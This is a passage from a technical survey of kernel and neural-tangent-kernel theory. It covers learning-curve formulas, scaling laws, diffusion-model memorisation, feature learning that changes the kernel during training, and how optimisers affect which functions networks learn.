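A large enough ridge can make the prediction accurate again. If the ridge δ is well above n^(−1/(1+χ)), the smoothing extends past the nearest training points, and the learned function near the boundary averages over many examples. In simulations with χ = 1, the formula matched the measured error for ridges above this value but not below it.

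KARE, which estimates test error from the training set, failed below the same ridge, likely because it averages the diagonal entries of (K_n + δI)⁻¹. These entries are small where training points are sparse, so the average is too large for the points near the boundary, and KARE underestimates the error there.

### Recovery in high dimension

Tomasini and colleagues extended the argument to d-dimensional data in which one coordinate determines the class and its density again falls as |x|^χ at the boundary. These results rest on scaling arguments, which they checked in simulations with d = 2. The nearest training point is now at a distance of about n^(−1/(d+χ)), and the true exponent is (1 + χ)/(d + χ). The spectral prediction is larger by a fraction χ/(d(d + 1 + χ)), which shrinks quickly with dimension. For χ = 1:

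| Dimension d | True exponent | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.183 |

They then divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups and compared their model with kernel regression on the images. They set χ to 1.5 and d to 35, an earlier estimate of the number of directions in which the images effectively vary. The model matched how the test error changed with the ridge.

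They also trained pairs of predictors on different training sets and measured the difference between their outputs on images the two classified differently. With a large ridge, this difference shrank rapidly as n grew. With a very small ridge, it only halved while n increased a hundredfold. Predictions near the class boundary therefore do not average out on real images either. However, for d = 35 and χ = 1.5, the true and predicted exponents differ by only about a tenth of a percent, which is too small to detect in a learning curve. This helps explain why the spectral prediction works on images even though its assumptions are false.

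### Proofs without Gaussian modes

Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, point out that the assumption of Gaussian mode values φ_i(x) fails even for common kernels. In their example, the inputs are one-dimensional and normally distributed and the kernel is Gaussian, yet the average of |φ_i(x)|³ grows without limit as i increases. Gaussian inputs therefore don't guarantee Gaussian mode values. Karkada and colleagues make the same distinction, since their work on images treats the data as approximately Gaussian, which is separate from the error formula's assumption about the modes.

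Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, split the modes into a top group and a tail, and proved that the formula holds even when the modes are not Gaussian, under two main conditions. Combinations of the top modes must rarely take values far from their averages. The tail must add almost the same amount to every diagonal entry of K_n and almost nothing to the other entries, so that it acts as a ridge. The measured error is then within a small percentage of the formula's value for nearly every training set.

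For data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the relative gap is at most about d^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 24 this is 0.45, which is a loose guarantee. However, the agreement was excellent in their simulations with d = 24 and up to 20,000 examples. They also proved that, under the same conditions, KARE is accurate even with zero ridge, which the proof by Jacot and colleagues does not cover.

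The general bound contains the factor

1/(δ + λ_(m+1) + λ_(m+2) + …)⁶,

where m is the number of modes in the top group. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−2) and the ridge is zero, the sum is about 1/m. For m = 10,000 the factor is then about 10^24, and the bound is useless. The counterexample of Tomasini and colleagues is in this category, so it does not conflict with the theorem. Misiakiewicz and Saeed also applied the formula to MNIST with the NTK of a five-layer network and no ridge, and it matched the measured errors. This is an experimental result, because nobody has verified the conditions for MNIST.

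Barzilai and Shamir prove upper bounds under weaker conditions. With a large enough ridge, their bounds have the same exponents that Cui and colleagues found under the Gaussian assumption. Without a ridge, the bounds are weaker. For example, when b = 1.1 and a = 2, the proved exponent for clean labels is 0.7, while the Gaussian theory gives 1.

With noisy labels and no ridge, they can prove only that the noise term grows no faster than about n^(2(b−1)), whereas the Gaussian theory predicts a plateau. The noise term may in fact keep growing. When they trained the CK of a three-layer network on pure noise, with inputs spread over a two-dimensional disk, the error appeared to grow without limit as n increased.

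The bound is also tighter in high dimension. For the NTK of a fully connected network with inputs on the surface of a ball in d-dimensional space, b is 1 + 1/(d − 1), so the bound allows growth of only about n^(2/(d−1)). The unproven cases mostly have few dimensions, little or no ridge, and rapidly falling eigenvalues.

### Scaling laws of large networks

The loss of large neural networks falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples, the number of weights or the amount of computation. Developers fit these scaling laws to small training runs and use them to plan large ones. A simple explanation from kernel theory is that each resource limits how many modes the network can learn.

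The error falls with the number of examples as a power law with exponent a − 1, as derived above. Bahri and colleagues argued that limited model size imposes a similar cut-off. A model with N random features and only its last layer trained can learn at most N modes, which suggests an error of about N^(−(a−1)) when data are plentiful. Training for t steps puts the cut-off at an eigenvalue of roughly 1/t. About t^(1/b) modes lie above it, so the error falls as t^(−(a−1)/b). If a = b = 2, doubling the data or the model size halves the error, but halving it by training longer takes four times as many steps.

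This argument derives one power law from another without explaining why the spectrum and the target power follow power laws. It also assumes a fixed kernel, but feature learning can change the exponents.

Testing the argument on language models is also difficult, because their kernels are too large to diagonalise. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found a quantity that needs no diagonalisation. For the network's current kernel, they define the spectral position as

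s_1p_1 + s_2p_2 + …,

where p_i is λ_i divided by the sum of all eigenvalues and s_i is the share of the squared loss gradient along mode i. For squared error, s_i is the share of the remaining training error in that mode. The position is near 1 if one dominant mode contains most of the error, and near 0 if the error lies in modes with small eigenvalues. It equals a ratio of gradient sizes, which one can compute during training at less than twice the usual cost.

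In the example with two inputs and eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, the level target starts with a spectral position of 0.98. After seven steps with α = 0.25, gradient descent has nearly removed the error in the constant mode, and the spectral position has fallen to 0.015.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained models of various sizes, all with the Llama 2 language model's architecture, on short stories and on predicting the next pixel of an image. The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in small models but kept falling to lower values in larger ones. They conclude that larger models learn from modes with eigenvalues too small for smaller models to use.

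Spectral bias predicts the fall during training. The comparison between sizes is harder to interpret, because the position also depends on the shape of the spectrum. If a kernel has N equal eigenvalues, the position is 1/N wherever the error lies. A larger model could therefore have a lower position only because its kernel spreads its weight over more modes. Nikolaou and colleagues repeated the image experiment with a parameterisation that keeps the strength of feature learning constant across widths, and the order of the models stayed the same. This rules out differences in feature-learning strength as the explanation, but not differences in the shape of the spectrum.

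They also found that the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues grew during full training, which offset roughly a factor of ten of the fall in spectral position. The sum stayed constant when they trained only the last layer. They state that establishing the mechanism would require interventions, such as holding the spectral position fixed. They did not estimate a and b and compare the resulting exponent with the measured scaling law, so the experiments support the general account of scaling but not its quantitative prediction.

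### Diffusion models and the modes that memorise

In the power-law account, error falls as a model learns more of the spectrum's tail. But a diffusion model that learns too much of the tail copies its training data. *First Learn, Then Memorize* attributes this memorisation to training on each image many times with different noise.

The paper considers n images in d dimensions, each with m noisy copies, and computes the eigenvalues of the nm × nm kernel matrix. In the simplest case, when n is large compared with d, the relevant eigenvalues form two groups. The upper eigenvalues are proportional to nm/d, and their eigenvectors follow the main directions in which the data vary. The lower eigenvalues are proportional to m, and their eigenvectors capture the noise that distinguishes copies of the same image. The lower group does not exist when there is only one copy per image.

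Gradient descent learns the upper group in a time independent of n and the lower group in a time proportional to n/d. Adding data therefore lengthens the period in which the model has learned the general structure of the images but has not yet memorised them. If training continues to convergence, part of the error remains however large n is, but stopping at the right time removes this part as n grows.

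To test this, the researchers used a convolutional NTK on small grey CelebA face photographs, keeping only the top r modes of the table. The model needed about the same number of modes to generate plausible new faces for different n, provided n was large enough. The number of modes at which it began to copy training images grew in proportion to n. With few images, copying began before the generated faces looked plausible.

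The upper group in the spectrum of these photographs contained about n eigenvalues, not the d that the theory predicted. This is probably because the variances of real images fall as a power law, which blurs the boundaries between groups.

The two groups also appeared in an ordinary finite-width network whose kernel changed during training. After the researchers trained it on 256 faces, 86% of the images it generated were copies, by a test that compares each generated image's distances to its two nearest training images. In another run, they penalised large weights, with a strength that followed the nth eigenvalue, to suppress the modes below it. The network then produced no copies over 10,000 steps, compared with about 50% without the penalty, and its test loss was no worse.

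## Networks whose kernel changes during training (2020–2026)

The formula for test error and the exponents that follow from it are derived for a fixed kernel. But the NTK is computed from the network's gradients, which depend on the weights, so training can change it. The initial spectrum may then be a poor predictor of what the network learns.

### When a network keeps its kernel

Researchers call training "lazy" if the kernel barely changes and "rich" if it changes substantially, as it does in feature learning. A very small network is enough to show the difference. Let its d inputs vary independently with variance 1, and let its output be

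f̂(x) = s × a × (b_1x_1 + … + b_dx_d),

where a and the b_j are weights and s is a fixed output scale. Its NTK is

K(x, x') = s² [a² (x·x') + (b·x)(b·x')].

Suppose a = 1 and every b_j = 0 at the start, so all d linear modes have the same eigenvalue, s². If the target is x_1 and data are unlimited, training changes only a and b_1 and stops when s × a × b_1 = 1. With small steps, a² − b_1² stays at its starting value of 1, and these two equations determine the final eigenvalues.

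| Output scale s | Growth of the eigenvalue of x_1 | Growth of the other linear eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 times | 1.01 times |
| 1 | 2.24 times | 1.62 times |
| 0.1 | 20.0 times | 10.5 times |

A network with a large output scale can produce the right output with a tiny change in its weights, so its kernel stays almost the same. If the scale is small, the weights have to grow, and the kernel grows with them. The mode that the network has learned also ends up with nearly twice the eigenvalue of the others.

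Widening a network can make it lazy, as a large output scale does, depending on how the starting weights and learning rates scale with width. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, require that a gradient step change the typical activity of a hidden unit by an amount that does not shrink with width. They show that this happens if the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector is proportional to √(outputs/inputs), and the same is true of each update to the matrix. The usual scaling in NTK theory and the standard scaling in practice both fail this condition.

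How much the kernel changes also depends on the learning rate and the size of the dataset. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, trained VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and tracked the effective rank of its kernel, which is roughly the number of modes that account for most of the sum of its eigenvalues. The rank dropped early in training, then settled about three times higher with a learning rate of 0.003 than with 0.01. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found that weights move less from their initial values when there are fewer images to fit, so a kernel prediction is more reliable for small datasets.

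### Finding the inputs that matter

A fixed kernel does worst on targets that depend on only a few of many inputs. The NTK of a fully connected network needs on the order of d^k examples to learn a product of k out of d random bits, even if the target contains only one such product. With 30 bits, there are 4,060 products of three bits, all with the same eigenvalue. By the conservation law for learnability, a kernel trained on 1,000 examples therefore learns, on average, at most a quarter of any one of them.

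A network whose kernel can change may be able to find the relevant inputs first. Consider the target

x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3,

and a hidden unit that outputs σ(w·x), where σ is the activation function. Early in training, the gradient for the unit's weight on input j is proportional to the average of f(x) x_j σ'(w·x), where σ' is the slope of σ. For input 1, the target's first term contributes the average of σ', which is ½ for a ReLU unit. All units therefore receive a strong signal about x_1.

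For input 2, the term x_1x_2 contributes the average of x_1σ'. This average is small at first, typically about 0.07 for a ReLU unit with random weights on 30 inputs, because the unit's slope hardly depends on x_1. Once the weight on x_1 dominates, the average rises to 0.5. Learning x_1 therefore makes x_2 easier to detect, and units that respond to combinations of x_1 and x_2 then make x_3 easier to detect.

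Targets like this are called staircase functions. In 2022, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz defined them generally as functions whose products can be ordered so that each contains at most one input that has not appeared before. The product x_1x_2x_3 on its own is not a staircase, and the network gets no such help with it. A fixed kernel gives x_1x_2x_3 the same eigenvalue whether it appears alone or in a staircase, so the initial spectrum does not reflect the difference.

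Multi-index functions, a related family, depend on the inputs only through a few directions, which need not line up with individual inputs. A general polynomial of degree 5 in 20 normally distributed inputs has 53,130 coefficients. For one that depends on just three directions, someone who knew those directions would have to estimate only 56.

### Networks compared with their own kernels

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) measured how much networks gain on such targets. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with four hidden layers and compared each with kernel regression using its NTK. The multi-index target was the kind just described, with 20 inputs, three directions and degree 5. The staircase target used eight of 30 input bits and was a sum of eight products of those bits, each with coefficient 1.

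| Degree | Products in the target | Share of target power | All products of that degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 30 |
| 2 | 3 | 37.5% | 435 |
| 3 | 2 | 25% | 4,060 |
| 7 | 1 | 12.5% | 2,035,800 |

(Their paper prints the staircase condition as "at least one" new input per product, which would admit x_1x_2x_3 alone. The target itself satisfies the correct version.)

On both targets, the networks and their kernels had similar test errors up to about 1,000 examples. With more examples, the networks' errors were lower by orders of magnitude. The conservation law implies that the kernel can learn at most 1% of a degree-7 product from 20,000 examples, so its error on the staircase target must be at least 0.98, or 12% of the target's total power of 8. A network with 2,000 units per layer, trained on the same number of examples, had a test loss of 0.0000002.

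The point at which the networks began to perform better than the alternative did not depend on their width under a scaling that preserves feature learning, and it depended only weakly on depth and learning rate. So it seems to depend more on the target than on the particular network.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the learning curve of a wide residual network stayed close to that of its NTK up to about 10,000 images. Göring and colleagues explain this by the cumulative power curves, which show that image labels, unlike the staircase target, have much of their power in the top modes of the initial kernel. Initial alignment therefore correctly predicts which of these tasks the kernel does well on, but it would badly underestimate how well the network learns the staircase target.

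Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a similar effect of sample size when they split the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Some networks did much better than their linearised versions, but mostly on larger training sets. Experiments with small datasets are therefore weak evidence that the kernel theory will hold at the sizes used in practice.

### How much the kernel changes

Göring and colleagues found that larger changes in the kernel did not go with lower test error, although one might expect them to if feature learning is what makes networks better than kernels. They measured the change as 1 minus the centred alignment between the NTK before and after training, and compared networks trained on real labels with networks trained on shuffled ones.

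On CIFAR-10, the measure did not separate the two. On the staircase target it did, since the kernel changed more with real labels once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and left the test error about the same.

That last result is odd, because a larger output scale should make training lazier, and a completely lazy network would do as badly as its kernel. Perhaps 3,000 passes through the data, with an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, still moved the weights far enough to change the kernel.

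The measure's failure is understandable, because it captures the size of the kernel's change but not its direction, which is what alignment measures. A network must change its kernel to outperform kernel regression with the initial kernel, but it can also change its kernel to memorise labels, even shuffled ones.

### The kernel turns towards the labels

In the VGG19 experiment, Baratin and colleagues found that the centred alignment between the kernel and the labels rose throughout training. The kernel's largest and average eigenvalues both grew more than a hundredfold, and the large ones grew fastest. The effective rank fell to less than a tenth of its initial value, and the top 40 of 1,000 eigenvalues came to make up more than 70% of the total.

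They also mixed 10,000 MNIST digits with 1,000 harder examples, either digits with random labels or Japanese characters. Alignment rose faster and reached a higher value for the ordinary digits. The changes in the kernel therefore add a bias towards easy patterns, beyond the bias of the initial kernel.

*Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) describes "silent alignment", in which the kernel's modes change while the kernel is still small and before the loss has fallen much. After that, only the kernel's overall scale grows.

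The small network from the beginning of this section does the same if its weights start small. Suppose s = 1 and a starts at 0.01. By the time a² has grown tenfold, the network's output is only about 0.1% of the target, so it has removed 0.2% of the squared error. But the eigenvalue of x_1 is already 1.9 times that of the other linear modes. Over the rest of training, the eigenvalues grow about a thousandfold, while the ratio rises only to 2.

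When this happens, the trained network computes the same function as kernel regression with its *final* kernel, because a change in scale only affects the speed of learning. Kernel theory still applies, but to a kernel that isn't known before training. Atanasov and colleagues found the effect in networks with small starting weights and inputs preprocessed to have equal variance in all directions. The effect was weaker without this preprocessing, so we can't assume it occurs with ordinary images.

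Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on labels derived from the 500th eigenfunction of its own initial kernel, and measured how the kernel's alignment with each of the first 1,000 eigenfunctions changed. Its alignment with the 500th grew far more than its alignment with any other, and the other alignments stayed roughly the same size relative to one another.

Aligning the kernel with the training labels can also make generalisation worse. In another experiment, they trained a ResNet18 on the sign of its 400th eigenfunction, then trained two linear models on the same labels, one with the network's initial kernel and one with its final kernel. The final-kernel model fitted the training data much faster, but its test accuracy was far lower than the initial-kernel model's and about the same as the ResNet's. The network had adapted to its training labels within a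 few steps, in a way that did not carry over to new images. On the ordinary two-group version of CIFAR-10, the same kind of adaptation greatly improved the accuracy of some networks.

### Ranking tasks by initial alignment

The initial kernel might rank tasks correctly by difficulty even if it mispredicts the network's error on them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by labelling CIFAR-10 images with the signs of various eigenfunctions of the initial NTK. Eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues should be harder for a linearised network to learn, and they were. The order was the same for the real networks, which were less accurate, took longer to train and moved further from their initial weights as the eigenvalues got smaller.

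On these tasks the linearised models did much better than the networks. On a second set of tasks, in which the target was a linear function along various directions, convolutional networks did much better than their linearised versions. Both sets of tasks showed the predicted order, but the kernel underestimated the networks' errors on the first set and overestimated them on the second.

Karkada and colleagues report similar evidence for fully connected networks trained in the feature-learning regime. On generated images like those in CIFAR-10, the networks learned Hermite polynomials in the order that the eigenvalue formula predicts for a fixed kernel.

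These results are encouraging, but the ranking cannot hold for every pair of targets. Suppose there are 1,000 input bits. One target is a random quadratic, the sum of all products of two bits with independent, normally distributed coefficients. The other is the three-term staircase x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3. A typical fully connected kernel needs about 500,000 examples to learn the quadratic, and about 166 million to learn the staircase's cubic term, which carries a third of its power.

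For a network, the order should eventually reverse as the number of bits d grows. No method can learn the random quadratic from far fewer examples than it has coefficients, so the cost rises as d². But Abbe and colleagues proved that a suitable network can learn a staircase from a number of examples proportional to d, a bound that Göring and colleagues include in their comparison of networks and kernels. (The constant in the bound grows extremely fast with the staircase's degree, so it does not say when the reversal happens.)

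Each task in the experiments is a single mode, a single linear function or a single polynomial. Initial alignment probably ranks such tasks well because none of them contains an easy part that helps the network learn a hard one. Whether natural tasks contain such an easy part has to be tested, and the CIFAR-10 curves suggest that the answer may depend on the amount of data.

### Choosing architectures without training them

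Yang and Salman suggested choosing a network by its spectrum and tested the idea on polynomials. Neural architecture search, in which software compares thousands of candidate designs, is a more practical version of the same problem. Training each candidate takes a lot of computation, so a score computed from the untrained network would be very useful.

*Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021) proposed the NTK's condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel table divided by the smallest. When this number is large, some modes train far more slowly than others. In *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021), its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.59, so for two architectures picked at random, the one with the lower condition number is more accurate about 80% of the time.

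Mok, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective*, checked whether such results hold more widely. They tested the condition number and two measures of the kernel's overall size on 1,000 architectures from each of several collections. They reproduced the good published results on NAS-Bench-201, the collection that earlier papers had used. The correlations were noticeably weaker on the other collections, and on two of them the correlations for both measures of size had the wrong sign. Changing the distribution of the initial weights also ruined the measures of size as predictors, even on NAS-Bench-201.

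NAS-Bench-201 may be an easy test because it contains architectures that hardly work at all. A group of 200 that Mok and colleagues drew from the low end averaged 11.55% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) points out that these scores mainly serve to rule out very bad candidates, and any positive correlation with performance is enough for that. Finding the best of several good architectures is harder, and the scores became unreliable within narrow bands of accuracy.

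In *When Training-Free NAS Meets Vision Transformer*, Zhou and Zhu found that NTK scores also did not work for vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images. They attribute this to the scores measuring how well a network learns low frequencies but not high ones.

None of this directly tests the claim about alignment, because none of the three scores uses labels. They depend only on the kernel's eigenvalues or overall size, and Wei and colleagues had already found that eigenvalues alone can rank networks in the wrong order. The justification for one of the scores is also weak, because it relies on the kernel's overall size being an upper limit on its smallest eigenvalue, which can be small even when that limit is high.

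Mok and colleagues proposed a score that uses labels, called label-gradient alignment. It correlated usefully with final accuracy only after the network had trained for a few passes through the data. They conclude that the kernels of modern architectures change too much during training for any score computed at initialisation to be reliable.

### Alignment measured after training

Replacing an unreliable initial kernel with the trained kernel can be circular, because training aligns the kernel with the function the network is learning. If the true target lies along the top modes of the final kernel, this may only show that the network has learned the target.

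Estimates from the training set fail for the same reason. Suppose there are 100 training examples with random labels of +1 and −1, and training has produced a kernel in which K(x_i, x_j) = y_iy_j for different examples and K(x_i, x_i) = 2. Predicting one example's label from the other 99 gives 0.99 times the correct label, a squared error of 0.0001, because the kernel still contains the left-out label. KARE gives almost exactly the same value. But the labels are random, so the error on new inputs is at least 1.

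Göring and colleagues counted how many top modes of a trained network's last-layer kernel are needed to reproduce 95% of the network's own output. This number did not distinguish real labels from shuffled ones. When they replaced the network's output with the true target, the resulting measure followed the test error closely. This second version measures alignment, but computing it requires knowing the target everywhere, and anyone who knows that can measure the test error directly.

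Baratin and colleagues computed alignment on held-out images as well as training images, which avoids confusing memorisation with learning. Because the held-out measurement needs labels for those images, it describes a trained network more than it predicts generalisation.

Some uses of a changed kernel are less circular. Mok and colleagues measured the kernel early in training and used it to predict final accuracy. Wei and colleagues took kernels from networks pretrained on ImageNet and used them to predict performance on other tasks. In both cases the kernel had adapted to some labels, but not to the outcome being predicted. A theory that derived the final kernel from the initial network, the data and the target would be better still, but so far such theories cover only simplified networks.

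### Faster learning curves

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan worked out one such case in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). With a fixed kernel and power-law spectra, the error falls with training time t as t^(−(a−1)/b). They found that feature learning improves this exponent if the target's complexity penalty under the initial kernel is infinite, which happens when b is larger than a − 1, but leaves it unchanged if the penalty is finite.

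A rough calculation shows why. To represent a target with an infinite penalty more and more accurately, the weights have to keep growing. Larger weights mean larger eigenvalues, as in the small network above, and so faster learning. Write τ for training time adjusted for this growth, so that the network has learned the modes with initial eigenvalues above about 1/τ. The penalty of the learned part then grows as τ^(1−(a−1)/b). In a network with two layers of weights, the scale of the kernel grows as the square root of that penalty. Since τ increases at a rate proportional to the kernel's scale, it grows as t^(2b/(a−1+b)), and the error falls as

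t^(−2(a−1)/(a−1+b)).

For a = 1.2 and b = 2, the exponent rises from 0.1 to 0.18. Halving the error then takes about 45 times as many steps, instead of about 1,000 times. For very hard targets, the exponent nearly doubles.

This may be relevant to images, because experiments by Wei and colleagues suggested that real labels effectively have an infinite penalty. However, the improvement is in training time and computation, and it comes mainly from the growth of the whole kernel, which makes every mode faster to learn. It therefore does not explain how a network learns a staircase from fewer *examples* than its kernel needs.

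### Where the bias comes from

When the kernel is fixed, the architecture and the data together determine its spectrum, which sets the order in which gradient descent learns the components of the target function. When the kernel changes during training, it is less clear whether the architecture, the data or gradient descent is responsible for which functions a network learns easily.

Some of the bias comes from the architecture. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues calculated how well the NTK aligns with linear functions when the inputs have equal variance in all directions, so any preference for certain directions must come from the network. The kernel of a fully connected network gives all these functions the same eigenvalue. The kernels of convolutional networks align much better with some directions than with others, and the trained networks did better on the directions with higher alignment.

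Other biases depend on the network's current state. When a weight matrix multiplies an activity vector, a gradient step changes the matrix by a sum of error signals, each multiplied by the activity for one training example. The step's effect on a new activity vector therefore depends on how much that vector overlaps with the training activity. In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for finite-width networks, including recurrent networks and transformers, and call it self-referential bias. To first order, gradient descent can only make corrections through patterns that the network's activity already contains.

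In experiments by Hazelden and colleagues, recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, were very slow to learn parts of the target that were poorly represented in their initial activity. This resembles spectral bias, but the relevant kernel is the current one, which changes with the network's activity. The theorem describes a single training step and does not predict where many steps will lead. Hazelden and colleagues checked the kernel formula on language models with up to 410 million parameters, but the evidence about slow learning comes from much smaller networks.

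In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) split images into Fourier waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). In images whose statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases carry the more complex structure, such as edges.

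They trained a two-layer network to tell photographs of cotton from photographs of lace, then tested it on images with the phases swapped between the two classes. Early in training the network did equally well on normal and swapped images, so it was using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped ones, because it had begun to use phases. The order of learning therefore depended on the type of statistic, regardless of frequency.

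Phases alone are hard to learn from. Ricci and colleagues prove that if the inputs have N dimensions with equal variance, and the classes differ only in the phase of one wave, a single unit trained on a new example at each step needs more than about N³ steps to detect the difference. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million, but real networks start using phases after far fewer steps.

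This seems to be because natural images have much larger amplitudes at low frequencies. When Ricci and colleagues set all amplitudes to the same value, learning slowed considerably. When they instead gave both classes the same natural amplitudes, learning sped up again, although the amplitudes now contained no information about the class. The same happened with a ResNet18 on ImageNet. Their theory suggests that the number of steps could fall from about N³ to nearly N if the relevant wave is among the strongest, but this part is a conjecture.

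These comparisons changed only the variance of the inputs, not the architecture or the optimiser. The result fits the Hermite formula for fixed kernels, in which a function along a high-variance direction has a larger eigenvalue. It also suggests why learning a staircase on random bits differs so much from learning a task on photographs. The directions with the most variance in photographs are often useful for the task, whereas the variance of random bits doesn't indicate which directions matter.

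### What the optimiser changes

Gradient descent learns a mode at a rate proportional to λ_i, but other optimisers do not have to. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, studied methods that rescale each step using the curvature of the loss. With a fixed kernel, the Levenberg–Marquardt method learns mode i at a rate proportional to

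λ_i / (λ_i + μ),

where μ is a setting that the user chooses. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 and μ = 0.01, the rates are 0.99 and 0.5, so the easy mode trains only twice as fast as the hard one, instead of a hundred times as fast. As μ goes to zero, this becomes the Gauss–Newton method, which learns all modes at the same rate, apart from those with eigenvalues too small to handle numerically. When Jiang and colleagues fitted a network to a sum of three sine waves, the errors at different frequencies fell at nearly equal rates early on, as predicted. The advantage faded once the network left the lazy regime.

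Spectral bias in training time therefore depends partly on the optimiser. But if the kernel is fixed, switching between these methods doesn't change the bias in the number of examples, because any of them that starts from zero and fits every example ends at the same function as gradient descent.

In practice the final results did differ. Jiang and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. This task is a standard example of grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it does well on new examples. Validation accuracy eventually reached 100% with the Adam optimiser. With a version of Gauss–Newton, it began to rise sooner but stalled at 45% despite further training. On MNIST, 2,000 steps of Levenberg–Marquardt also shortened the delay but left accuracy lower, and switching to a variant of Adam afterwards restored it.

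Jiang and colleagues conclude that the curvature-based methods quickly learn what they can with the initial kernel and then stay close to it, whereas Adam goes on to change the kernel. This fits the theory, since optimisers that fit the same data with a fixed kernel should show no such gap. If this is right, the optimiser affects generalisation mainly by influencing how the kernel changes, and two networks with the same initial spectrum, data and target can have very different test errors.
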